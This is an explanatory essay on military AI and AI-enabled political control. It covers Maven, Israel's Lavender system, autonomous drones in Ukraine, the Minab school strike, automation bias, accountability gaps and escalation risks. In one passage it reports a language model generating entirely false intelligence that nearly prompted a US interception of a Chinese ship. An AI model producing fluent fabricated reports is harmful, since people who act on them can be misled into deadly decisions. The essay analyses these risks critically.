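# Military Automation and AI-Enabled Political Control: The Risks, National Regulation and Racing Between States

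## What are military automation and AI-enabled political control?

Military automation means handing tasks in warfare to machines, from sorting intelligence to firing weapons. The machine can be as simple as a landmine, which explodes without an operator present. AI-enabled political control means using AI to monitor, predict, deter or punish political activity. Any type of government can do this, including an elected one whose police use facial recognition on protesters.

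Armies have used AI for decades. In the late 1980s the United States developed software to plan the transport of troops and supplies, as Mishra, Pandey and colleagues recount in *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025). In 2017 the Pentagon founded Project Maven to bring AI to its forces. For years, their drones had recorded more video than analysts could watch. The project's main product, the Maven Smart System, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. In September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a command for autonomous warfare, as Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. In December the Pentagon was still working out how to set it up.

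### One attack, from sensor to strike

Militaries treat an attack as a cycle. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reduces several published doctrines to four phases: commands set the goals, staff find targets and choose how to hit them, a unit carries out the mission, and analysts assess the result. Real operations move back and forth between these phases, but the order is good enough for following one strike. Maven is a convenient example because so much about it is public.

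Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy's mobile missile launchers. People set that goal, and Blanchard and Bruun think AI support for setting such goals is still more aspiration than practice. The military then searches for the launchers using data from drones, satellites, radars and intercepted signals. At US Central Command, Maven drew on 179 sources in 2024. A computer-vision model, software that learns from examples to recognize objects in images, scans the video and draws a box around a vehicle that looks like a launcher. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. The software then ranks the aircraft and missiles within reach, and an officer can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer orders the strike from the same screen, a crew fires, and a drone films the target afterward so analysts can judge the damage.

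Until the order to strike, the software in this example is a decision-support system, which recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. Its advice can be a description (a launcher is here), a forecast (it will move tonight) or a recommendation (hit it with this missile). The software starts to decide in practice when people act on its labels or rankings without examining them, and it starts to act when somebody connects it to the weapon.

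Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, already offers that connection. Its representatives told the defense publisher Janes in May 2026 that a person can approve a target and leave the system to link sensor and weapon, as Rozouvan reports in *Special Report*. In one example, the platform sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only has to release the missile. Palantir is describing its own product, so its account is poor evidence of how often armies work this way.

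Militaries are attracted to AI because it can reduce the number of people needed for targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven had roughly 20 people in its targeting cell and matched the performance of the best-known targeting cell of the Iraq war, which had drawn on more than 2,000. Targets can be people as well as vehicles. Israel's Lavender system reportedly picks out individuals as suspected militants.

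### Approving an attack, or only supervising it

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that the weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. The weapon compares these readings with a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and attacks if they match. The person who switches the weapon on therefore chooses a kind of target, but which object it hits, and when, depends on events on the ground. This does not require AI. Mines work this way, as do some gun systems that shoot down incoming missiles.

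Most armies have so far kept tight limits on how they use such weapons. According to the ICRC, armies generally use them against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the exception. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening as armies invest in swarms and in loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it.

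Specialists describe the operator's role by its place in a "loop" of decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches these terms to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but an operator watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon needs no further intervention.

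A weapon that needs an operator's approval won't attack if the operator does nothing, whereas one that the operator only supervises will. Supervision is therefore a safeguard only to the extent that the operator has time to understand the attack and object. That may be why the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes, includes supervised weapons.

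The same weapon can operate autonomously or under human control. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, describes a newer example, the Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had hunted retreating fighters in Libya autonomously, but the manufacturer rejects that reading. An outsider could not determine whether either drone was used autonomously by inspecting it, because the answer depends on settings and orders.

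Even "selected by an operator" is ambiguous. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the commander selected the individual tanks that the drones then search for.

The boundary between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is even less clear. Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that bias and speed together can turn an operator into a passive approver, so that the decision-support system effectively works as an autonomous weapon. Much of the debate over rules is therefore about human judgment, meaning how much of the decision to use force a rule requires humans to make. States disagree on how much is enough. The US directive calls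 for "appropriate levels", and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that this does not require a human in the loop. A commander's broader decision about how, when, where and why to use the weapon can satisfy it.

### From a camera to an arrest

A system of political control also works in steps. For example, a woman might attend a march against her government.

The first step is collection. Street cameras film a person, her phone reports its location to the network, and she posts a photograph. Each record reveals little by itself. The second step joins the databases. A phone number, license plate or identity number links her location to her address, job, travel and relatives. Much of the system's power comes from this routine matching of records, which police using older files could do only slowly and for few people.

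Identification comes third. Face-recognition software turns the face in the video into a string of numbers and measures how closely it resembles stored photographs. Somebody has to choose how close a resemblance counts as a match. A lower threshold identifies more of the marchers but also wrongly matches more people who were never there. Errors can also be more common for some groups than for others. Unal and Richard (2024), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a paper from the UN disarmament office, cite a test of commercial face-analysis software with error rates of 0.8 percent for light-skinned men and 34.7 percent for dark-skinned women. That test dates from 2018 and concerned software that guessed a person's sex, so the figures do not carry over to today's identification systems, but the lesson that error rates can differ between groups still applies.

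Fourth, a model scores her. It might estimate how likely she is to organize another march, or move her up a list of people for the police to watch. The last step is action, such as a visit from an officer, a refused passport, a deleted account or an arrest. Here too, software can advise an officer, make the decision in practice because the officer never checks its advice, or act by itself, as when a station gate rejects her ticket. China's policing platform in Xinjiang combines several of these steps.

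Unlike a missile strike, political control can work without reaching the last step. If the woman's neighbors believe that the cameras recognize everyone, they may stay at home, and no official has to do anything to them.

Operators also use the same cameras to find burglars and missing children. Whether a use is political depends on whose conduct they monitor and why, and that can change after a city has bought the system. Repurposing means using a system for something other than its original purpose.

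### What the law protects, and when

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies once an armed conflict exists. It limits how armies fight but does not forbid killing enemy combatants. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists three principles that govern any attack. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to aim only at the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. In the ICRC's view, machines may carry out technical tasks, but humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, and they remain accountable for that decision.

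Human rights law covers far more than the law of war. It protects life, liberty, privacy, free expression, peaceful assembly, fair trial and equal treatment, and it binds governments in peacetime and in war. Governments may restrict several of these rights, but a restriction must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and be proportionate to that aim. This test differs from proportionality in the law of war, which weighs civilian deaths against military gain.

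The two bodies of law overlap in wartime. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the right not to be arbitrarily killed continues in war, and that humanitarian law then determines which killings are arbitrary. A soldier on a battlefield may use an armed drone against an enemy combatant who threatens nobody at that moment, whereas a police officer at a peacetime demonstration may use one to kill only as a last resort to protect life. Most of the legal debate on autonomous weapons concerns the battlefield, and the ICRC's 2025 paper expressly excludes law enforcement.

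### Two senses of stability

Stability between states means that rivals have little reason to start a war and that a crisis or limited clash does not grow. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. A government may escalate deliberately, inadvertently, by taking a step that it considers modest but its opponent considers intolerable, or accidentally, through an act that nobody ordered. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of accidental escalation, in which an autonomous weapon on a border patrol mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. Unal and Richard add that faster systems leave leaders less time to find out what happened.

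Within a state, stability means that political conflict does not turn into a coup, a revolt or a civil war. But a government can also stay in power by frightening its opponents into silence. The country may then look calm even though nobody can safely object, so a government's survival does not prove that its society is stable, let alone free.

### Why study them together?

The two practices use the same data. Police can use a phone's location to find a protester, and a military can use it to aim a missile at a fighter. Blanchard and Bruun describe an Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", that reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a chosen target reaches a given place, which is surveillance whether or not a strike follows.

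Military automation and AI-enabled political control also share suppliers and software. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the gap between civilian and military applications is unusually small in modern AI, so advances move easily from one to the other. Mishra and colleagues report that the Chinese state deliberately integrates the civilian AI sector with the military, and that laws compel companies to cooperate with state security organs on request. In the United States, a dispute over one contract involved both subjects. The AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude supplied Maven's language functions, restricted the model's use for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both restrictions, Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. The dispute was partly about future uses, since the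 Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

Military automation and AI-enabled political control can both fall under national-security exemptions, which are clauses that place military, intelligence or police uses outside a law's limits. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defense or national-security purposes. Governments also defend both practices with the same argument, that a rival will get ahead if they hold back. But some systems belong to only one category, such as a gun that protects a ship from missiles or censorship software.

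### National rules and treaties

National regulation consists of the rules a state imposes on its own officials, forces and companies. A state can make or change these rules quickly, but they don't bind other countries. They can be statutes, which a legislature passes, or internal orders, which a ministry can rewrite. Directive 3000.09 is an internal order that the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House told the department to review and update it within 90 days. Congress has not written the directive's content into law, but a statute requires the department to notify Congress of any change within 30 days.

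A treaty binds its member states to one another, and no government can rewrite it alone, which makes it slower to negotiate. The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus, so any one state can block them. The ICRC (2026) wants new binding rules, whether they are agreed there or elsewhere. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states pressed for binding language on human judgment and control at the March 2026 session, and that delegations remained sharply divided. Mishra and colleagues found in November 2025 that no global agreement regulated military AI. Older treaties still apply to it, including the Geneva Conventions and the main human rights covenants, but states often need national rules to implement them.

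National AI rules do not necessarily restrain the governments that make them. Since 2022, China has required companies to register algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. This gives the state a central record of the software that selects what its citizens read.

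## How does automated targeting lead to wrongful deaths?

Under humanitarian law, a civilian death in war can be lawful if the harm was proportionate or resulted from an honest mistake made despite precautions. Automation can contribute to unlawful deaths at several points. Software may list the wrong person as a target, an officer may approve the listing without checking it, and a bomb may hit a house that the target left hours earlier.

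### How Lavender produced names

The most detailed public account of such failures concerns Israel's Lavender system. *‘Lavender’*, Abraham's investigation published by the magazines +972 and Local Call in April 2024, draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war in Gaza.

By their account, the army gave the software data on people it already knew as operatives of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned which characteristics these people shared and looked for them among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It then gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target.

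The full list of inputs is secret, but the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a very similar machine in a 2021 book. It would draw on phone contacts, social media connections, photographs and battlefield information. A person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or if they often changed phones or addresses. These are poor clues in a war, when people flee their homes, lose their phones and borrow others.

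Human Rights Watch (2024) explains why such a system is likely to list civilians. It believes that Lavender, or a similar system, uses "positive unlabeled learning", in which the training data contain some people whom the army has labeled as militants and a much larger group whose status it has not confirmed. Without confirmed civilians to learn from, the software has to infer which traits suggest that someone is a civilian. Somebody whose contacts and movements resemble a militant's can therefore get a high score without having done anything threatening.

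Abraham's sources said the software wrongly marked people such as police officers, civil defense workers, relatives of militants, men who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry. If so, part of the error came from people who labeled civil servants as "Hamas operatives", and the software then repeated that error across the population.

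About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the selected names by hand and judged 90 percent of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could not identify men who had been listed by mistake.

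Even a correct listing could lead to wrongful deaths. The sources said that the army preferred to strike junior militants at home, and that in the first weeks it allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each one. Software estimated how many people were in a house by reducing the prewar number of residents by the share of the neighborhood that had supposedly left. A house with ten residents counted as holding five if half the neighborhood had left, even if three displaced families had moved in. One source described a target who was home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere by 3 a.m., when the air force bombed the building with two other families with children inside.

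The army rejected this account in a statement that The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) reproduces in full. The army denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify every target and that officers assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, likewise describe the tools as only a preliminary part of targeting, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024).

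The denial that any such system exists is hard to believe. In February 2023 the head of Unit 8200's AI center gave a lecture about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and described ranking the results and setting a threshold. The dispute about verification is harder to settle, partly because the army described what its directives require and the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be true. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the army's systems. The 20-second figure comes from one officer and concerns junior militants early in the war. Another source said the mass bombing of such targets lasted only a week or two.

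### What does "10 percent error" mean?

News reports often turn Abraham's figure into the statement that Lavender was "90 percent accurate". That phrase can describe two very different systems.

If 10 percent of the names on a target list are wrong, a list of 10,000 names contains 1,000 people who should not be on it. At 20 seconds a name, one officer can approve the whole list in about 56 hours, or seven working days.

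Suppose instead that a classifier, meaning software that sorts people into categories, correctly classifies 90 percent of fighters and 90 percent of non-fighters. It assesses a million people, of whom 1 percent, or 10,000, are fighters. It flags 9,000 of the fighters and misses 1,000, but it also wrongly flags 99,000 of the 990,000 people who are not fighters.

| | 10% of listed names are wrong | Classifier is right about 90% of all people |
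|---|---|---|
| Names on the list | 10,000 | 108,000 |
| Fighters on the list | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Others on the list | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Share of the list that is wrong | 10% | about 92% |

Most people on the classifier's list are not fighters, because fighters are so rare in the population. Even a small error rate among so many civilians adds more names than a high success rate among the few fighters. To find 9,000 of the fighters while wrongly listing only 1,000 other people, the classifier would have to flag only about one non-fighter in a thousand. An army whose supplier claims "90 percent accuracy" therefore needs to ask whether that means the share of fighters the classifier finds or the share of people on its list who are fighters.

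Lavender's 10 percent error rate refers to names on its list, since staff drew their sample from people the system had already selected, so 99,000 is not an estimate of its errors. Applying the rate to the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked at its peak gives 3,700 innocent people, but this is not an exact count because the rate probably varied with the threshold for attack. B. said that officers used a lower threshold on days when they ran out of targets. A lower threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, which probably raises the share of wrong names.

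The staff counted a name as correct if the person was affiliated with Hamas, but Hamas also governed Gaza and employed civilians, so an affiliated person was not necessarily a lawful target. Abraham does not explain how the staff verified each person's affiliation. If they relied on the same phone records as the software, they may have repeated some of its mistakes. The 10 percent figure also excludes relatives and neighbors who died in strikes on correctly listed men.

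### Why do people approve bad advice?

A human reviewer could catch many of these errors if willing and able to disagree with the software. Several experiments have tested how readily people do so.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They might then receive a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser seemed.

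People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little, and it leveled off among those who knew most. A soldier with a brief introduction to AI might therefore be more prone to this bias than one with none. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also affected how often people switched their answers. The study measured what participants already knew about AI and did not train them, so it does not prove that more training would cure the bias. The participants were members of the public, not trained targeting staff.

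*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulated drone warfare experiments with more than 500 participants. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how a given image had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot commented on each answer, but its advice was random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer in most cases, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70 percent to little better than guessing. The task was deliberately hard, so participants had reason to doubt themselves, as does an analyst looking at blurred video.

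In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge defendants in mock criminal cases. Some saw a supposed AI system's advice before making a judgment, and others saw it afterward. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when participants saw it first. Officers using Lavender also saw the software's output first, because a name reached them only after the software had scored it.

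These experiments make automation bias a credible danger, but they cannot establish how often it leads to deaths, and it may not be the main explanation for wrongful deaths involving Lavender. Abraham's sources said they were told to treat the system's output essentially as an order, and that superiors shouted at them for more targets. An officer who obeys such instructions may have no automation bias. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems from democratic and authoritarian states, including Lavender, and identified weak compliance by users as one of the features that can nullify human oversight. A minimum review time would do little good if officers used it only to check a target's sex.

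### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports at least 157 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren. Other counts range from 150 to 175.

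The immediate cause is fairly well established. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a US military investigation's preliminary finding that officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The school building had once been part of the Iranian base next door. Sources who spoke to The Washington Post (2026) also pointed to US responsibility and a probable intelligence error.

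The US military had several chances to correct its targeting data before the strike on the school in Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials described an unreleased Pentagon review. By 2017, walls appear to have separated the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main target database. Three sources told CNN that officials also received repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026).

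AI's role in the strike is disputed. There is no public evidence that a computer-vision model mistook the school for a military building. Futurism reports that the officials who described the preliminary findings called the strike "human error". It is also unclear which software the officers used. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve the version of Maven that runs on Claude.

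A more plausible charge is that AI helped the military act on a bad record before anyone could question it. Legal scholars Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI "did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence", but turned it into operational decisions faster and left fewer opportunities for verification. Bloomberg's sources likewise listed overreliance on AI among the causes. Maven had cut hours of staff work to minutes, and some personnel reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

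Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The addition is only weak evidence that the software was at fault, since a company can improve a product that did not fail, but it suggests that such a check was feasible.

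Other causes had nothing to do with AI. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. Old data can also lead to deaths without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and blamed outdated maps. The newsletter's headline, in which the Pentagon "blames AI", therefore overstates its text. AI may have contributed through speed and misplaced trust, but the error was in a database that people had failed to maintain.

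Speed is the hardest of these factors to measure. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces attacked about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, or one every 69 seconds. Many teams work in parallel and may have prepared some targets long before the war, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. To find out whether AI made the difference at Minab, investigators would need to know who reviewed the school's file, how long they spent on it, and what Maven displayed to them.

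The Pentagon may already have those answers. According to KEYT, members of Congress said an investigator submitted a first report in April and Central Command had held it since. In July, the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) found that there was still no final public accounting. In September, a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation.

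### When no person approves the target

With Lavender and Maven, a person could at least have stopped the strike. With an unsupervised autonomous weapon, nobody can.

Ukraine reportedly tested such a weapon on Russian soldiers in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist in June 2026 that ten quadcopters had flown to a section of the front and switched on an AI-powered "Terminator mode", in which they attacked any target they found there. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, and treats it as unconfirmed.

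The evidence that Ukraine's autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers is thin. Ars Technica reports that there was apparently no video feed. Piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the Ukrainians concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them, but something else could have done so in such a heavily contested area. The account also comes from someone who sells drones and had an interest in advertising them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

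If the account is true, the deaths were not necessarily wrongful. But soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are not lawful targets, and nobody was watching to check whether these men were in either group. The same drones would have been far more dangerous in a place where civilians still lived.

A better-documented case followed on July 6, 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators examined debris from this and other attacks and found that the drones had cameras but no antennas through which a pilot could have steered them. The drones also contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The investigators said that an unencrypted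 module held terrain images for navigation and code showing which objects the drone would recognize, such as propane tanks.

From this they reconstructed the attack. Operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, where its software would select an exact target, most likely the propane tanks. On the way in, the drone hit a wall and exploded near the three victims.

Most of this evidence comes from one side in the war. Nvidia confirmed that photographs of modules from two other drones showed its product, but the New York Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes in its summary of Kramer's article. The missing antennas and lack of radio signals are good evidence that no pilot was steering, but weaker evidence of what the software was targeting.

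The case is also a poor example of a machine choosing to kill civilians. As far as anyone knows, the software had not selected the student or the two men. They died because the drone failed to reach its target, and a preprogrammed drone without AI could have failed in the same way. People had chosen to attack a gas station in a city. Ukrainian air defense officials said that Russia had been aiming at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks. Unless the station had a military use, the attack would have been unlawful even if the drone had hit its target.

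### Could automation spare civilians?

Supporters of military AI argue that it should be compared with existing warfare, not with perfect judgment. An artillery shell lands where it was aimed even if a school bus has just arrived there, while a weapon with a camera could in principle detect the bus and abort the strike. Kramer reports that some experts would require AI in weapons for this reason. Software also does not panic or seek revenge. B., who had lost people in the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

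Minab is the most concrete example in support of this view. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for automated cross-checks against public sources such as Google Maps, which could flag anomalies for a person to review. A program that compared the military's record with recent satellite images might have saved the school.

But the evidence that automation has spared civilians is poor. The Israeli army said that Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to attack, helped to reduce civilian casualties. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that critics call this claim unproven. Testing it would require comparing civilian deaths in similar strikes with and without the software. According to Abraham's sources, the army saved time by no longer assessing who had died in strikes on junior militants. If that is right, the army did not collect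 the data needed to support its claim for those strikes.

The software may also identify objects less accurately than people do. According to 2024 Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. These figures are two years old, and newer models may do much better, but they would still need testing in smoke and snow and against an enemy trying to deceive them.

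Civilian deaths can rise even as strikes become more accurate, if the army also strikes more often. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes and kills two civilians in each, or 200 in total. If it then adopts software that halves the civilian deaths per strike but finds targets three times as fast, it could carry out 300 strikes and kill 300 civilians. Lavender allowed the Israeli army to go after tens of thousands of junior militants, whom it had not routinely tracked before the war. RUSI's analysis similarly concludes that AI could refine targeting, but that Israel used it more for speed than for accuracy.

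The case for automation is therefore strongest for software that can only remove targets from a list. If such a program mistakes a barracks for a school, the army loses time or a target, whereas a program that wrongly adds a name can get a family killed. Even software that only removes targets can do harm if people rely on it and check less carefully themselves, as the personnel who reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence may have done.

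### Who is to blame when no one chose the victim?

On the question of who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, the international lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes, "The drone operators selected a target category, not a victim" (*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, 2026). International criminal law generally requires intent and knowledge tied to a particular attack. A commander is unlikely to be convicted if a weapon kills somebody unforeseeably while out of sight and out of contact. The engineers who trained the software did not order the attack, and the software cannot stand trial. Lawyers call this an accountability gap, in which someone has died wrongfully but no individual meets the conditions for guilt.

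One reply is that commanders are already held responsible for using weapons whose victims they never see. A gunner who shells a town does not choose individual victims, but a court can convict an officer who deliberately directs fire at civilians. On this view, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon is responsible for deciding where, when and against what to use it.

That reply works well for Zaporizhzhia. If the operators knowingly sent the drone to a civilian gas station, a prosecutor would not need to show that they wanted to kill that student. It works less well when a commander has picked a lawful target and the software attacks something else. A gunner can predict roughly where a shell will land, but an operator may not be able to predict what a trained model will misclassify as a tank, especially in surroundings absent from its training data. The commander could still be at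 fault for using an inadequately tested weapon, but recklessness is harder to prove than an order to attack civilians, and not every court treats it as sufficient for a war crime.

Responsibility for wrongful deaths is hard to assign with decision-support systems because many people each make a small part of the decision. In Lavender's case, somebody labeled ministry employees as Hamas operatives, somebody else set the threshold, and an officer approved a name in 20 seconds. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Each of these people could reasonably say that the others were supposed to catch the mistakes.

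Woodcock and Dorsey warn that speed may also change what counts as negligence. The law judges commanders by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. If every commander approves targets within seconds because software lets them, a hasty check may begin to look reasonable. Woodcock and Dorsey do not think this excuses anyone, and Minab may show why. If analysts had warned for years that the database was out of date, the relevant commanders knew or should have known that relying on it could lead to a missile strike on a school. The Asser Institute's analysis goes further and finds it hard to argue that those responsible did not at least consciously accept the risk.

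A state can also be responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no court can identify a guilty individual. Victims' families could claim compensation on that basis, although they would often need the state's cooperation to prove what happened. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants the treaty that states are discussing in Geneva to add enforceable duties for states and liability for the companies that build these weapons. Claims against either a state or a company would depend on records of what the weapon detected and why it attacked, but for the drones near Bakhmut there was apparently not even a video.

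## Could military AI start or widen a war?

The strikes in Gaza and Minab killed people in wars that governments had already chosen to fight, but AI could also contribute to an unintended war.

In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce an intelligence report. The report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*), but the intelligence was "entirely false", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Both articles draw on a CNN report that cited four sources (Slashdot, 2026, *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War*).

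It is less certain that an interception would have led to war. In 1993, the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors found none, and China protested but did not fight. However, the inspectors searched the Yinhe in a Saudi port with China's agreement, whereas an armed boarding at sea could have killed crew members.

### How a crisis could get out of hand

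AI can leave leaders with less time to decide. Suppose two navies face each other off a disputed island, and one acquires software that can plan a strike on the other's ships in ten minutes instead of a day. The opposing admiral, who knows about the software, could once have waited overnight while diplomats asked about a suspicious maneuver. Now he might lose his fleet if he waits, so he asks for permission to fire first.

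The faster planning in this scenario is realistic, since Maven has already cut hours of targeting work to minutes. It is harder to show that leaders would respond by attacking early. Faster work by their own staff could even give them more time to think, because they would receive the same options sooner, so the danger comes mainly from the other side's speed.

Software can also raise a false alarm. A surveillance program might have learned what an invasion looks like from old military exercises. After an earthquake, a neighboring country moves trucks and field hospitals toward the border, and the program reports preparations for an attack. The government calls up its reserves. The neighbor sees this real mobilization and calls up its own. Each government now has good evidence that the other is preparing for war. The report about the Chinese ship shows that false intelligence from AI can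 lead to military preparations. Automation bias makes people less likely to stop a false report, and a language model's false reports are as fluent as its true ones.

A third danger arises when two automated systems react to each other. For example, two rival countries might patrol a strait with armed drones. The first country's drones are programmed to jam any aircraft that comes too close, and the second's are programmed to fire at the source of any jamming. Each rule looks defensible by itself. But if one of the second country's drones drifted off course at night, the first country's drones would jam it, the second's would open fire, and a patrol boat could sink before either headquarters had alerted a minister. Nobody could have tested the two systems together, because each country keeps its software secret.

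Trading programs produced a financial version of this in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when they helped drive US share prices sharply down within minutes before prices largely recovered. Nobody has the authority to suspend a fight between two hostile forces the way a stock exchange can suspend trading. In 2020, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published a wargame set in a future Asian crisis where autonomous systems were common. The systems' speed led to escalation that the human players had not intended, although one game cannot show how often this would happen.

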